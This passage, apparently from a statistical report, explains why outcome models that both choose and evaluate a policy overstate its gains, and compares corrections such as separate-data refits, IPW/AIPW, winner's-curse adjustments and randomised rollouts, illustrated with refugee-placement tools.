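1. Fit the model to all the data and choose the policy.
2. Draw a bootstrap sample and refit the model to it.
3. Use the refitted model to estimate the value of the original policy.
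4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a few hundred times and look at the spread of the estimates.

A narrow spread across bootstrap samples shows that the estimate doesn't depend much on a few particular cases, but the estimate can still be far from the truth because every sample is drawn from the same data, including any lucky results. Suppose 40 of 90 similar people in one town found work, although their true chance was 0.34. The policy may pick that town because of its luckily high employment rate of 0.44. In bootstrap samples the rate mostly varies between 0.34 and 0.55, but it averages 0.44 rather than the true 0.34.

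If all the errors in the 43-town example were this kind of sampling noise, the refitted models would predict an average gain of 0.11, the same false gain as the original model. With 1,000 people, the extra noise from resampling almost cancels out, so about 95% of the refits would predict a gain between 0.106 and 0.113. Models that don't simply average past outcomes can behave differently. In the refugee simulation by Bastani and colleagues, bootstrapping left the false gain unchanged for one kind of model and reduced it for two others.

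Some analysts also choose a new policy each time they refit the model, which can look even more reassuring. If the errors were independent, every refit in the 43-town example, even on entirely new data, would predict a gain of about 0.11 for its own policy. Yet two such policies would send only about one person in 43 to the same town. The predicted gain is stable because each model's errors inflate it by about the same amount. Analysts would see the problem if they compared the recommended towns rather than the predicted gains.

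### A second model fitted on separate data

Fitting the second model on different cases removes the chance errors that bootstrap samples carry over from the original sample. Bastani and colleagues describe a full version with four samples: one to fit the first model, one to choose the policy, one to fit the second model and one to evaluate the policy using the second model.

Suppose a share $c$ of the variance of the model's errors is common to all fits, and the rest is independent from one fit to the next. The policy picks towns where the first model's error is high. With normally distributed errors, the second model's error for the same person and town is on average $c$ times as large, so

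$$\text{false gain under the second model} = c \times 0.11.$$

The table compares the procedures when no policy can produce a gain. The bootstrap entries are based on the same assumption as above, that predictions from models refitted to resampled data are centred on the original predictions.

| Evaluation procedure | False gain, all errors independent | False gain, 80% of error variance shared |
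|---|---|---|
| Same model chooses and evaluates | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Same policy, model refitted on bootstrap samples | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| New policy with each refit | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Same policy, second model on separate data | 0 | 0.09 |

With 80% of the variance shared, further models fitted on separate data would all give nearly the same estimate as the second one, with a standard deviation of about 0.0007. The fall from 0.11 to 0.09 is the part of the predicted gain that came from independent noise. The remaining 0.09 could be a real gain or a shared error, and the analyst can't find out which by fitting more models of the same kind.

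Splitting the data can also increase the shared part of the error. With 33,000 cases in four equal samples, each model trains on only 8,250 cases. A flexible model then needs more regularisation, which tends to bias every fit in the same direction.

### Why every ridge regression makes the same error

In the ridge regression example of Bastani and colleagues, a person's average outcome is $bx$ in both locations, but few past arrivals went to A. The model predicts $ux$ in A and $(u+v)x$ in B, so the correct coefficients are $u = b$ and $v = 0$. (The full model also has a coefficient for the location itself, which stays near zero.)

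Ridge regression minimises the average squared error plus a penalty of $\lambda(u^2+v^2)$. The correct coefficients have a penalty of $\lambda b^2$. An even split, $u = v = b/2$, fits the data for B equally well but has half the penalty.

The policy sends people with negative $x$ to A and everyone else to B. If $x$ has a standard normal distribution, the model's estimate of this policy's value is

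$$\mathbb{E}[ux\,\mathbf{1}(x<0)] + \mathbb{E}[(u+v)x\,\mathbf{1}(x>0)] = \frac{v}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.4v.$$

The terms in $u$ cancel because $x$ averages zero. Setting $v = b/2$ gives the false gain of about $0.2b$. If 99% of past cases went to B, the model's mean squared error against the true averages is only $0.01 \times (b/2)^2 = 0.0025b^2$.

A real penalty doesn't produce an exactly even split. If $q$ is the share of people who went to A and $\lambda$ is small, the solution is approximately

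$$v \approx \frac{b}{2 + q/\lambda}.$$

The table gives exact solutions for an unlimited sample with $q = 0.01$.

| Penalty, λ | Coefficient v | Mean squared error against the truth | False gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.45b | 0.0045b² | 0.18b |
| 0.01 | 0.33b | 0.0011b² | 0.13b |
| 0.001 | 0.08b | 0.00007b² | 0.03b |
| 0.0001 | 0.01b | 0.000001b² | 0.004b |

With 33,000 cases, $b = 1$, a noise variance of 1 and $\lambda = 0.1$, models fitted on separate data sets would predict gains that differ by only about 0.002. Evaluating the policy with a second model would therefore confirm almost the whole false gain. (A calibration curve for A alone would show the error.)

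Bastani and colleagues prove a general version for finite samples. With high probability, the model's error is small, separately fitted models nearly agree, and the policy's value is overestimated by at least $b/(3\sqrt{2\pi})$, or about $0.13b$, minus a remainder. If the penalty follows a suitable schedule as the sample grows, the model's error and the remainder go to zero. Because the constants in the proof are loose, the guaranteed overestimate at 95% confidence is above zero only with about 14 million cases or more, although the table shows that the effect occurs with fewer.

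The proof also sets $\lambda$ to at least 64 times the share of people in A. Both $\lambda$ and the share shrink as the data set grows, but the penalty stays far larger than the share. More data remove the false gain only if the ratio of the penalty to the share, $\lambda/q$, goes to zero. The squared error here is an average over cases, so the total penalty is $n\lambda$ for $n$ cases. When the share in A is fixed, the false gain persists if $\lambda$ is also fixed, but disappears if the total penalty is fixed, because $\lambda$ then falls as $n$ grows.

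An analyst who tuned the penalty for predictive accuracy would often choose a much smaller one. With $b = 1$, a noise variance of 1 and 330 people in A, the penalty with the lowest expected error on new cases is about 0.00006, which leaves a false gain of only 0.002. If $b$ were 0.1, the best penalty would be about 0.006 and $v$ would average 0.027, over half of its maximum of 0.05. But $v$ would have a standard deviation of 0.025 across refits, so the refits would visibly disagree. In this simple model, the false gain is both large and stable only when the penalty is heavier than the one that predicts best.

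That makes the example less worrying for a model with two coefficients and a well-tuned penalty. Models with many inputs are harder to protect this way, because analysts usually tune one penalty for all the coefficients. A penalty that suits most coefficients can be too heavy for the coefficient on a rare country of origin or a small town. Bastani and colleagues argue that such coefficients are common in practice, and that random forests and boosted trees regularise in ways that can cause similar errors.

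### Cross-fitting only the outcome model

AIPW can remove errors that all the models share, but only with outcomes that were not used to choose the policy. A common precaution is *cross-fitting*, in which the analyst predicts each person's outcome with a model fitted on other people. If the analyst cross-fits only the outcome model and keeps a policy learned from all the data, the estimate can become even more optimistic.

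Li tested this with policies that treat a fixed share of people. In eight simulated settings with known true effects, ordinary AIPW overstated the policy's value by 6% to 39% when the same data were used to learn and evaluate the policy. Cross-fitting only the outcome model made the bias 16% to 36% larger. Also relearning the policy for each fold, using only data from the other folds, and evaluating it on the held-out fold reduced the bias by 58% to 92%.

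An invented case shows why the first procedure fails. Suppose the logging policy treated people with probability 0.5. One treated person had an outcome of 0.9, although the average for such people is 0.5. A model fitted with this person's outcome might predict 0.6 for them. If the new policy also treats them, their AIPW term is

$$0.6 + \frac{0.9 - 0.6}{0.5} = 1.2.$$

A model fitted without this person predicts 0.5, which is correct, but the term rises to

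$$0.5 + \frac{0.9 - 0.5}{0.5} = 1.3.$$

With the second model, all of the person's luck counts as prediction error, which the weight then doubles. The first model's prediction already includes some of that luck, so the weight doubles less of it.

This matters when the policy is learned from the same outcomes. Among people who were treated, such a policy tends to recommend treatment for those whose good luck raised their predicted benefit, and not for those whose bad luck lowered it. The unlucky outcomes then drop out of the correction because the logged action no longer matches the policy. If the policy came from other data, good and bad luck would cancel out.

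Li derives an exact formula for the difference between the two estimates, but the formula doesn't predict how large the difference will be. In a follow-up test with different kinds of model for the policy and the outcomes, cross-fitting increased the optimism on four of five data sets and barely changed it on the fifth. Seven of the eight main settings used the same set of personal records, so the percentages may not apply to other populations. The three data sets from randomised trials with yes-or-no outcomes also had no upward bias to remove.

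### Which policy the split evaluates

Relearning the policy in each fold changes what the analyst is estimating. With five folds, the result is the average value of five policies, each learned from 80% of the data. This average estimates how well the learning method does with that much data. The agency, however, will probably use a sixth policy, learned from all the data.

In two settings, Li compared the fold-based estimate with the true value of the policy learned from all the data. The average errors were small, at +0.017 and −0.019, compared with +0.181 and +0.237 for ordinary AIPW.

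When data are scarce, a policy's apparent value can be much higher than its true value. *Debiasing In-Sample Policy Performance for Small-Data, Large-Scale Optimization* (Gupta, Huang and Rusmevichientong, 2021) gives an example with 100 projects, of which 14 are truly worth 1 each and 86 are worth −1 each. The analyst has three noisy measurements of each project and accepts every project with a positive average. The accepted projects appear to be worth 18.36 in total, but their true total value averages 2.97.

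Leave-one-out cross-validation chooses projects using two of the measurements and scores them on the third. It estimates the policy's value at −1.86, which suggests that accepting no projects would be better. This is almost exactly right for a policy based on two measurements, whose true value averages −1.87. But the analyst has three measurements, and a policy based on all three is better than accepting no projects.

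### Corrections that use all the data

Statisticians have developed corrections that avoid this loss of data. Gupta and colleagues add a little more noise to each estimate, solve the optimisation problem again and measure how much the best predicted value changes. From this change they estimate how much of the original predicted value comes from noise, and subtract it. In the example with 100 projects, their corrected estimate averages 2.95, compared with a true value of 2.97.

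The same idea works in the 43-town example if all the errors are sampling noise of known size. The policy's predicted value is $0.34 + 2.19\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the errors. Raising $\sigma$ by a tenth, from 0.05 to 0.055, raises the predicted value by 0.011. The full amount of noise therefore adds ten times that, or 0.11, which is the whole false gain. But if 80% of the error variance comes from a bias that all fits share, the analyst can measure only the other 20% as sampling noise. The correction then removes 0.02 of the false gain and leaves 0.09, as a second model on separate data does.

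*Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2018) corrects the winning option's estimate for having been selected because it was the highest. If the estimates are independent and normally distributed, the winner's estimate follows a normal distribution cut off below the runner-up's estimate. The corrected value is the true value at which the observed estimate would be the median of that distribution.

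Suppose the winner's estimate is 0.45, the runner-up's is 0.40 and both have a standard error of 0.05. The corrected value is about 0.43. If the runner-up's estimate were 0.44, the corrected value would fall to about 0.29, because such a narrow win is weak evidence that the winner is good. This method's confidence intervals can become extremely wide when the leading options are close, so Andrews and colleagues also propose a hybrid method that limits the width. *Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024) notes that the hybrid intervals have the stated coverage on average over all possible winners, but not for each particular winner. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (2026) develops another method that has coverage for each particular winner and also produces a bias-corrected estimate.

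Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, construct a confidence interval for the winning option's value that accounts for its selection from among the others. If 43 options are equally good and their errors are independent, the interval must extend about 3.2 standard errors on either side of the estimate, instead of the usual 1.96. Their method, the *zoom correction*, gives a narrower interval when most options are clearly worse than the best, and approaches the ordinary interval when there is one clear winner. It also works when the options' errors are correlated in unknown ways.

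The bootstrap can also correct an estimate if the analyst repeats the selection in each bootstrap sample. For each sample's winner, the analyst subtracts its estimate in the original data from its estimate in that sample. The average difference estimates how much selection inflates the winner's estimate. Xu, Thomadsen and Zhang (2025), in *The Winner's Curse in Data-Driven Decision-Making*, propose a modified bootstrap for this purpose and report that it works well in most of the marketing settings they studied, including A/B tests and personalised targeting.

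The ordinary bootstrap corrects too little when the options are equally good. In the 43-town example, it would estimate the inflation at about 0.08 instead of 0.11, leaving a false gain of 0.03. The original predictions differ only because of noise, but the bootstrap treats those differences as real, and the winner's curse is weaker when the options really do differ.

No single correction is best in every case. Berman and colleagues simulated experiments with two treatments. They chose the winner on one half of the data and estimated its value on the other, then swapped the halves and averaged the two estimates. This method gave the least biased estimates of the winner's value unless the treatments differed greatly, in which case the uncorrected estimate did best.

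All these corrections assume that the estimates are right on average before anyone selects a winner. Gupta and colleagues state this assumption about their data. Zrnic and Fithian define an option's true value as the average of its estimate over repeated samples, so their interval for a biased model covers the model's average prediction. In Bastani and colleagues' straight-line example, every data set gives the same prediction of 0.995 for the chosen treatment level. An interval around 0.995 would be correct by Zrnic and Fithian's definition, although the actual outcome is 0.

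The assumption holds in a randomised experiment that compares a few treatments, each given to everyone in its group, because each group's average outcome is an unbiased estimate. Bastani and colleagues conclude that the corrections can't be extended to policies that choose a treatment for each person, which is true when the estimates come from a biased outcome model. But an agency that knows the assignment probabilities could draw up a short list of policies and estimate the value of each with IPW on new data. Those estimates would be unbiased before the agency picked the best policy, so it could use the corrections to adjust the chosen policy's estimate.

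## Checks that test the policy instead of the model

When an agency estimates a policy's value with IPW on new data, it relies on what happened to people who received the recommended action, so errors that all its models share cannot inflate the estimate. Other checks also test the policy directly, and two of them, a simulation and a randomised rollout, work even when few people in the log received the recommended action.

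### Comparing predictions with outcomes in matched cases

The simplest check uses matched cases, meaning people whom the logging policy happened to send where the new policy would:

1. Set aside logged cases that play no part in fitting the model or choosing the policy.
2. Find the town that the policy recommends for each of these people.
3. Keep the people whom the agency sent to that town.
4. Compare their average prediction with the share who found work.

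In the 43-town example, this comparison reveals the full inflation of 0.11.

If the logging policy assigned some towns more often than others, an unweighted comparison can miss most of the inflation. Suppose it sent 90% of people to North and 10% to South, and the new policy recommends each town to half of 1,000 people. The predictions are correct for North and 0.20 too high for South, so the new policy's estimated value is 0.10 too high. About 450 people were sent to North as recommended and 50 to South, and the predictions for these 500 people are 0.02 too high on average. Weighting each person by one over the probability of their assignment makes each match in South count nine times as much as one in North, which raises the average error to 0.10.

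The correction term in AIPW is this same weighted gap. With an even lottery over $K$ towns and $M$ matches among $N$ people, the term equals

$$\frac{KM}{N}\,\big(\bar Y_{\text{matched}} - \bar\mu_{\text{matched}}\big),$$

where the bracket holds the matched people's average outcome minus their average prediction. About one person in $K$ matches, so the factor in front is close to 1. AIPW therefore starts from the model's 0.45 and subtracts about 0.11. An analyst who reports the correction separately also shows readers how far the model was off.

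With 1,000 test cases, there are about 23 matches, and the gap has a standard error of about 0.09. An inflation of 0.11 would then be statistically significant only about one time in five. The analyst needs about 130 matches, or 5,700 test cases, to detect it four times in five.

### Estimating the policy's value on fresh data

IPW and AIPW can estimate the policy's value from the same cases. A good outcome model makes AIPW less noisy than IPW, but not always by much. With 1,000 cases in the 43-town example, the standard error is about 0.12 for IPW and 0.10 for AIPW, and even a perfect outcome model would only reduce AIPW's to 0.09. Most of the noise is chance variation in whether the few matched people find work.

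The policy may use the test cases' personal characteristics, but not their past towns or outcomes. Bastani and colleagues (2025) prove that IPW remains unbiased under this rule. Using these characteristics helps when towns have limited places, because the best town for one person then depends on who else is arriving.

Portugaly and Pfeiffer (2018), in *Unbiased Estimation of the Value of an Optimized Policy*, estimate a policy's value without setting aside a test set. They draw many bootstrap samples and learn a policy from each. Each person is missing from about 37% of the samples, and only the policies learned without that person decide their treatment. The decision therefore can't depend on the person's own assignment or outcome, and Portugaly and Pfeiffer prove that this makes IPW and AIPW unbiased. However, the estimate is for decisions made this way, whereas an agency would probably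 combine all the learned policies to place new arrivals.

### Overlap and effective sample size

Before computing any estimate, an analyst can check how much of the log bears on the new policy. The *effective sample size* is the number of equally weighted cases that would give about the same precision as the weighted ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

Here $w_i$ is one over the assignment probability for a matched case and zero for any other. With 43 equally likely towns, the effective sample size equals the number of matches. In the example with North and South there are 500 matches, but the 50 in South have such large weights that the effective sample size is only about 180.

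Li used simulated logs to test whether effective sample size predicts errors in IPW estimates. The important factor was how closely the logging policy's choices matched the new policy's. When the logging policy followed the same scores as the new policy, the median effective sample size was 56% of the cases, and IPW was off by more than 10% in 8% of settings. When it followed unrelated scores, these figures were 19% and 32%. Across all the logs, effective sample size had an AUC of 0.85 for flagging errors above 10%, and 0.83 on a set of simulations Li had not used to develop the check.

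An analyst usually has only one log, and the check was much weaker within a single log. Li ranked 12 combinations of policy and budget within each of 450 logs. The median rank correlation between effective sample size and error was −0.11, and the correlation had the right sign in only 58% of the logs. Effective sample size can therefore help an agency decide which data to collect or buy, but it helps little in deciding which of several policies the agency can evaluate reliably. The cut-offs that worked in one set of simulations also did not work in others.

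Estimated assignment probabilities can make the check misleading. Li replaced the true probabilities with estimates from three kinds of model. The AUC stayed at 0.84 with a flexible model, but fell to 0.54 with logistic regression and to 0.05 with a single average probability for everyone. In the last case, the logs that looked safest had the largest errors. A constant probability gives every match the same weight, so the effective sample size is just the number of matches. In Li's logs, matches were most common where the true probabilities were most extreme, which is where a constant is most wrong.

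The share of settings in which IPW's own error exceeded 10% also rose, from 6% to between 37% and 63% depending on the model, while AIPW's typical error hardly changed. Li's logging policy was unusually hard to estimate, so these failure rates are probably near the high end.

### A simulation in which no policy can help

An analyst can also test the whole procedure on invented outcomes:

1. Keep the real people and the real assignments.
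2. Generate new outcomes from a process in which no policy can produce a gain.
3. Refit the model, choose a new policy and estimate its gain, exactly as with the real data.
4. Repeat with fresh outcomes a few hundred times.

Any average gain in the results is inflation. Bastani and colleagues ran a simulation of this kind for refugee placement.

The invented outcomes can still differ between people and between towns. Suppose person $i$'s chance of finding work is $a_i + b_t$ in town $t$, where $a_i$ depends only on the person and $b_t$ only on the town. If every town fills its $c_t$ places, the expected number of people who find work is

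$$\sum_i a_i + \sum_t c_t\,b_t$$

whatever the placement. Moving someone to a better town only moves someone else out of it. If towns have no limits, the analyst must also make the $b_t$ equal, since otherwise sending everyone to the best town would produce a real gain.

This check doesn't depend on matches, so it works with many towns and few cases. It also catches errors that tests on separate data cannot. In the ridge regression example, the penalty halves the effect of a personal characteristic in the rarely used location, and each simulated data set would reproduce the false gain.

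But the simulation reveals only the errors that arise with the invented outcomes, and these may be smaller than the real ones. One example is the straight line through the origin that misses a sudden drop at the highest treatment level. If a no-gain simulation set the outcome to 0.5 at every level, the fitted line would have a slope of 0.75. The policy would choose the highest level, where the line predicts 0.75, a false gain of 0.25. The analyst would know that something was wrong, but the real overestimate is much larger, at nearly 1.

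The analyst also can't correct the real estimate by subtracting the simulated gain. If the 43 towns truly differed for each person with a standard deviation of 0.10, the model would predict a gain of 0.24. Subtracting the 0.11 found in the simulation leaves 0.13, but the true gain would be 0.20, because real differences weaken the winner's curse. The simulation shows whether the procedure can produce a gain of the reported size when the towns don't truly differ, but it doesn't show that the policy is useless.

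### A randomised rollout

The agency can also randomise which policy places each new arrival, as the Swiss trial did. Everyone placed by the new policy then provides an outcome under it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in employment from 34% to 39% with the usual 5% significance test, the agency needs about 1,450 people in each group, or 2,900 in all. With 1,000 suitable arrivals a year, that would take about three years.

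A trial can still mislead about the policy's value elsewhere. Clinical trials often leave out patients with other illnesses, and people who volunteer may differ from those who don't. Ek and Zachariah (2023), in *Externally Valid Policy Evaluation from Randomized Trials Using Additional Observational Data*, reweight trial results to match the target population's characteristics and let the analyst state how wrong the weights might be. In one example, when they allowed the odds behind the weights to be wrong by a factor of two, the share of people for whom they could give an informative limit on losses fell from 95% to 90%. A small trial would also miss crowding effects that appear only when the policy places everyone.

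### Why the log runs out of cases

A trial of 2,900 people is small compared with the log that IPW needs for the same job. If $M$ people match and about 34% of them find work, the standard error of their employment rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.34 \times 0.66}{M}}.$$

With 23 matches, the standard error is about 0.10. A gain must be about 2.8 standard errors to have an 80% chance of being detected, so detecting a gain of 0.05 requires a standard error of 0.018. That takes about 700 matches, or 30,000 test cases if there are 43 equally likely towns. The table gives the figures for other numbers of towns, assuming the old employment rate is known.

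| Towns | Matches per 1,000 test cases | Standard error with 1,000 test cases | Test cases needed to detect a gain of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | 0.02 | 1,400 |
| 5 | 200 | 0.03 | 3,500 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.05 | 7,000 |
| 43 | 23 | 0.10 | 30,000 |

An agency with 33,000 cases would barely have enough to test the policy, and it also needs data to fit the model and choose the policy. If it kept half for testing, the smallest gain it could reliably detect would be about 0.07. Real towns receive unequal numbers of people, which reduces the effective sample size further.

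These figures explain the "medium data" problem that Bastani and colleagues describe. Analysts can use every case to check a model's accuracy, stability and calibration, but only the matches to check its policy. A model can therefore pass the usual checks on a dataset that is far too small for IPW to test its policy precisely.

In the 43-town example with 1,000 test cases, the model-based estimate has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.44 to 0.46, while the IPW interval would typically run from about 0.10 to 0.58. The IPW interval contains both the true value of 0.34 and the model's estimate of 0.45, so it can't be used to rule out the model's estimate. Someone comparing the two intervals is likely to prefer the narrow one, even though it excludes the true value.

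### Making a policy easier to test

Pooling similar actions increases the number of matches. Suppose the agency sorted its 43 towns into five equally likely groups, and the policy recommended a group and then drew a town from it by lottery. About 200 of every 1,000 people would match instead of 23. The agency would give up any gain from choosing among towns in the same group, so it should group towns that suit the same people.

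Banerjee, Chandrasekhar and colleagues (2025), in *Selecting the Most Effective Nudge*, did something similar in a large randomised trial of ways to encourage childhood immunisation in Haryana, India. The trial combined reminders, incentives and other measures at different strengths, producing many possible packages. They pooled versions of a treatment when the data could not distinguish their effects and dropped packages that seemed ineffective. They then estimated the effect of the best remaining package, correcting for the winner's curse. They report that this package increased measles immunisations by 44%, and that the most cost-effective package increased immunisations per dollar by 9.1%. The packages were not tailored to individuals, which makes the problem easier than refugee placement.

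Grouping people instead of towns reduces the inflation but doesn't add matches. If the policy in the 43-town example had to make one recommendation for each of 20 groups of 50 people, the false gain would fall from 0.11 to about 0.015, provided people in the same group did not share errors.

Bastani and colleagues (2025) account for the later test when they choose the policy. Their method, *inference-aware policy optimization*, searches for policies with the best trade-off between the predicted gain and the predicted *z-score*, which is the gain divided by the standard error of the later IPW estimate. Most of these policies are partly random. If the new policy gives a person the same chance of each town as the old one, that person's outcome drops out of the comparison and adds no noise.

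Suppose a coin toss assigned 1,000 people to two towns. The better town raises the chance of work by 0.10 for half of them and by 0.02 for the other half. A policy that always picks the better town raises the average chance of work by 0.030 over the coin toss. With a typical amount of noise, its expected z-score is 2.0, and it has about a 52% chance of passing a 5% significance test. The policy with the highest expected z-score also sends everyone in the first half to their better town, but gives people in the other half only a 60% chance of going to theirs. Its gain is smaller, at 0.026, but its expected z-score is 2.4, so it has about a 67% chance of passing.

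The researchers applied the method to a trial that randomly assigned about 680,000 pharmacy customers to receive one of 22 text messages about flu vaccination or no message. They used about 475,000 people to fit the model and 203,000 to test the policies. The model predicted that sending each person the message with the highest prediction would increase the vaccination rate by 20%. The IPW estimate was an increase of 3.5%, which was not statistically significant. Even in a trial this large, only about 9,000 people in the test set had been assigned the message the policy would choose, and a 3.5% increase is less than one percentage point.

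The new method found a policy that assigned a single message to about half the people and randomised the rest. Its increase was similar, and significant at the 95% level. Another policy, which randomised everyone, achieved half the increase, but that increase was significant at the 99% level. The researchers identify these two policies by the significance tests they passed. If they also chose them because they passed, the confidence levels are somewhat too high. The model greatly overestimated the gains of the new policies too, so IPW is still needed.

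In simulated refugee data with 9,455 test cases, the model predicted large gains whether or not the choice of town mattered. When the town made no difference, none of the new method's policies passed the significance test. When each person's chances varied slightly between towns, with a standard deviation of about 0.04, the policy that followed the highest predictions failed the test, but the new method found policies with similar gains that passed at up to the 99% level.

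In *Policy Learning with Confidence* (2025), Chernozhukov, Lee and colleagues choose the policy with the highest lower confidence limit instead of the highest estimate. Suppose one policy has an estimated value of 0.40 with a standard error of 0.01, and another has 0.43 with a standard error of 0.04. Subtracting two standard errors gives 0.38 and 0.35, so the method picks the first policy and reports that its value is probably at least 0.38. The number of standard errors to subtract depends on how many policies remain under consideration, so the researchers reduce it by first discarding those that are clearly worse. In one of their examples, this lowered the number to 2.0 but led the method to pick a noisy rival slightly more often.

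### Judging models and estimators by the decision

In earlier work on pricing, Besbes, Phillips and Zeevi proposed judging a model by the decision it leads to. They point out in *Testing the Validity of a Demand Model* (2010) that managers usually care more about how well a decision performs than about the model's statistical validity. They developed a statistical test that takes the decision's performance into account and applied it to real data. The straight line through the origin fits well but leads to the worst possible decision, while a demand curve that fits badly at prices nobody would charge can still lead to the most profitable price.

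Cross-validation can also test estimates of a policy's value instead of a model's predictions. Cief, Kveton and Kompan (2025) use it in *Cross-Validated Off-Policy Evaluation* to choose between estimators such as the model-based estimate, IPW and AIPW. They repeatedly split the log in two, apply each estimator to one part and compare the result with an unbiased IPW or AIPW estimate from the other. They then choose the estimator with the smallest squared differences, after penalizing those whose differences vary a lot between splits.

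On nine data sets with known answers, the method avoided the worst estimator and was more accurate on average than two earlier methods. It worked well even where AIPW, its benchmark, was a poor estimator. But the benchmark has to be unbiased. Cief and colleagues found that a biased one tends to favour estimators with a similar bias.

The method minimises squared error, so it doesn't always reject an inflated estimate. With 1,000 cases from the 43-town example and IPW as the benchmark, the average squared difference would be about 0.04 for the model-based estimate and 0.06 for IPW, so the method would tend to choose the model-based estimate. With 10,000 cases, the figures would be about 0.015 and 0.006, so it would tend to choose IPW.

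### When the model-based estimate is more accurate

With 1,000 cases, it is reasonable to prefer the model to IPW if the goal is a low squared error. The model's estimate is always 0.11 too high, while IPW is unbiased but noisy enough that its typical error is 0.12.

Li found a clearer advantage for models. When the policies were learned on separate data and their true values were known exactly, the median error was about 3% of the policy's value for both the model-based estimate and AIPW, compared with 6% for IPW. Model-based estimates beat IPW by a larger margin on records of 11,400 pairs of twins, where each twin's outcome stood in for the other's counterfactual. On data from three randomised trials, where Li had only noisy estimates of the true values, the methods performed about equally well.

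These comparisons involved only two actions and a flexible outcome model, and the separate data had already limited the winner's curse. Li also found that the model-based estimate's 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 89% of the time. On the synthetic data, the cruder outcome model nearly tripled the error of the model-based estimate but raised AIPW's error only from 3.7% to 4.9%. Li therefore recommends AIPW when the quality of the outcome model is uncertain.

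More test cases also favour AIPW. With 10,000 test cases in the 43-town example, AIPW's typical error would fall to 0.03, but the same model's estimate would still be 0.11 too high.

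## Refugee placement: a simulation with no possible gain and a re-analysis of real data

Two research teams have built tools that recommend where refugees should live. Both teams checked their models carefully, then used the same models both to choose placements and to predict the benefit. In 2026, other researchers tried this method on simulated refugees whom no placement could help, and it still predicted large gains. One of the two teams replied with estimates from real refugees' outcomes.

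### Two placement systems

Bansak, Ferwerda and colleagues (2018), in *Improving refugee integration through data-driven algorithmic assignment*, described the algorithm behind a tool now called GeoMatch. It works in three stages:

1. For each location, fit a separate model to the refugees who went there, and use it to predict each new arrival's chance of finding work.
2. Combine the predictions for the members of a family into one score per location, normally the chance that at least one of them finds work.
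3. Find the placement of families with the highest average score, without sending any location more families than it really received.

If two adults have predicted chances of 0.3 and 0.4 in a town, the family's score there is 1 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.58. This assumes that one adult's success doesn't depend on the other's.

In the American study, the researchers used records of 33,782 working-age refugees from one large agency. They tested the algorithm on 919 people who arrived in the third quarter of 2016 and had no family ties that decided their location. Of these people, 34% had work 90 days after arrival. The model predicted 48% under the algorithm's placements, a rise of about 41%. In Switzerland, where the government assigned asylum seekers to cantons at random, the model predicted that employment in the third year would rise from 15% to 26%, or by about 73%.

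The other tool, Annie MOORE, serves HIAS, an American resettlement agency. It uses a single logistic regression for all locations, then searches for the placement with the most predicted jobs, subject to each location's capacity and services. Its developers had much less data, with 2,486 refugees for training and 498 for testing. In most of the scenarios they tried, the model predicted that employment would rise by 22% to 38%.

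### How the teams checked their models

The GeoMatch team chose gradient-boosted trees for their accuracy and calibration on held-out cases, according to Bastani and colleagues. On the American data, the trees made 28% fewer classification errors than a constant guess. The predicted gains stayed large each time the team varied the test period, the length of the training data or the way of combining predictions within a family.

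The Annie MOORE team used nearly every check in this report. They used cross-validation to choose the penalty strength that gave their model the highest AUC. The penalized model misclassified 20% of the refugees who arrived in 2017, compared with 26% for a plain logistic regression. The penalized model also predicted that 158 of these 498 refugees would find work, and 159 did. Boosted trees predicted only 143, which was one reason the team preferred the penalized model.

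The AUC was 0.80 for the chosen model and 0.79 for both the boosted trees and the plain regression. The plain regression had no location-specific effects, so it had little basis for preferring one town to another. Its AUC was nearly as high because AUC mostly measures how well a model ranks people.

The developers then refitted their model on bootstrap samples and re-evaluated the same placements. In almost all scenarios, average predicted employment was within 2% of the original figure, which they took as evidence that uncertainty in the model had not inflated the gain.

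### A simulated agency where placement cannot help

Bastani and colleagues built their simulation to resemble the American data in the 2018 study. They drew ages, education levels, countries of origin and other characteristics in the proportions that the study had reported. A lottery then sent each simulated refugee to one of 43 locations, again in the real proportions. The chance that person $i$ finds work in location $t$ is

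$$\tfrac{1}{2}f_X(i) + \tfrac{1}{2}f_L(t),$$

where $f_X$ depends only on the person and $f_L$ only on the location. The locations differ a great deal, with a standard deviation of about 0.12 in the chance of work, but because the two effects simply add, no placement that fills every location can raise employment.

The researchers fitted each kind of model to 33,000 simulated refugees. They then used it to place 1,000 new ones, limiting each location to the number of refugees the lottery had sent there, and recorded the predicted gain. They repeated the placement and evaluation for 250 sets of new refugees. They also refitted each model on 250 bootstrap samples, the check that the Annie MOORE team had used.

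| Model | Resembles | False gain, evaluated with the same model | False gain, evaluated with bootstrap refits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression with a LASSO penalty | Annie MOORE | Moderate | At least as large |
| Honest random forests, one per location | Neither tool | Moderate | Mostly gone |
| Gradient-boosted trees, one per location | GeoMatch | Around 60% | Smaller, but still large |

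A LASSO penalty shrinks coefficients and sets many of them to zero. Honest forests use one part of the data to decide how to divide people into groups and another part to estimate each group's average.

Bastani and colleagues report that all three models were well calibrated and that their ROC curves showed fairly accurate predictions. A false gain of 60% over a baseline of 34% is about 20 percentage points, more than the 14 points the 2018 study predicted for real refugees.

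The boosted trees had to learn separately from each location's data how age, schooling and the other characteristics affect employment. Only 28% of the training refugees could be placed anywhere, like those in the test set, an average of about 215 per location. In the earlier example with 43 identical towns, a false gain of 20 points requires prediction errors with a standard deviation of about 0.09, which is the sampling error of an employment rate based on 26 people.

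For the LASSO model, Bastani and colleagues blame misspecification, meaning that the model has the wrong form. Suppose two towns have one place each. One person has a 0.10 chance of work in town 1 and 0.30 in town 2, and a stronger candidate has chances of 0.30 and 0.50. Either way of placing them produces 0.60 jobs on average. But logistic regression adds effects on the log-odds scale, so without an interaction between person and town it can't reproduce these four chances. With unlimited data, spread evenly over the four combinations, it predicts 0.12, 0.28, 0.28 and 0.52. Its predictions add up to 0.64 jobs if the stronger candidate goes to town 2 and 0.56 if the two people are swapped.

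Adding an interaction term could fix this, but the LASSO penalty shrinks such terms, so every bootstrap refit would make much the same error.

IPW estimates were correct on average for every model. But their standard error was about 0.12, or 35% of the baseline, so an analyst with only one IPW estimate often couldn't have rejected the false gain of 60%.

### What the simulation implies for the real systems

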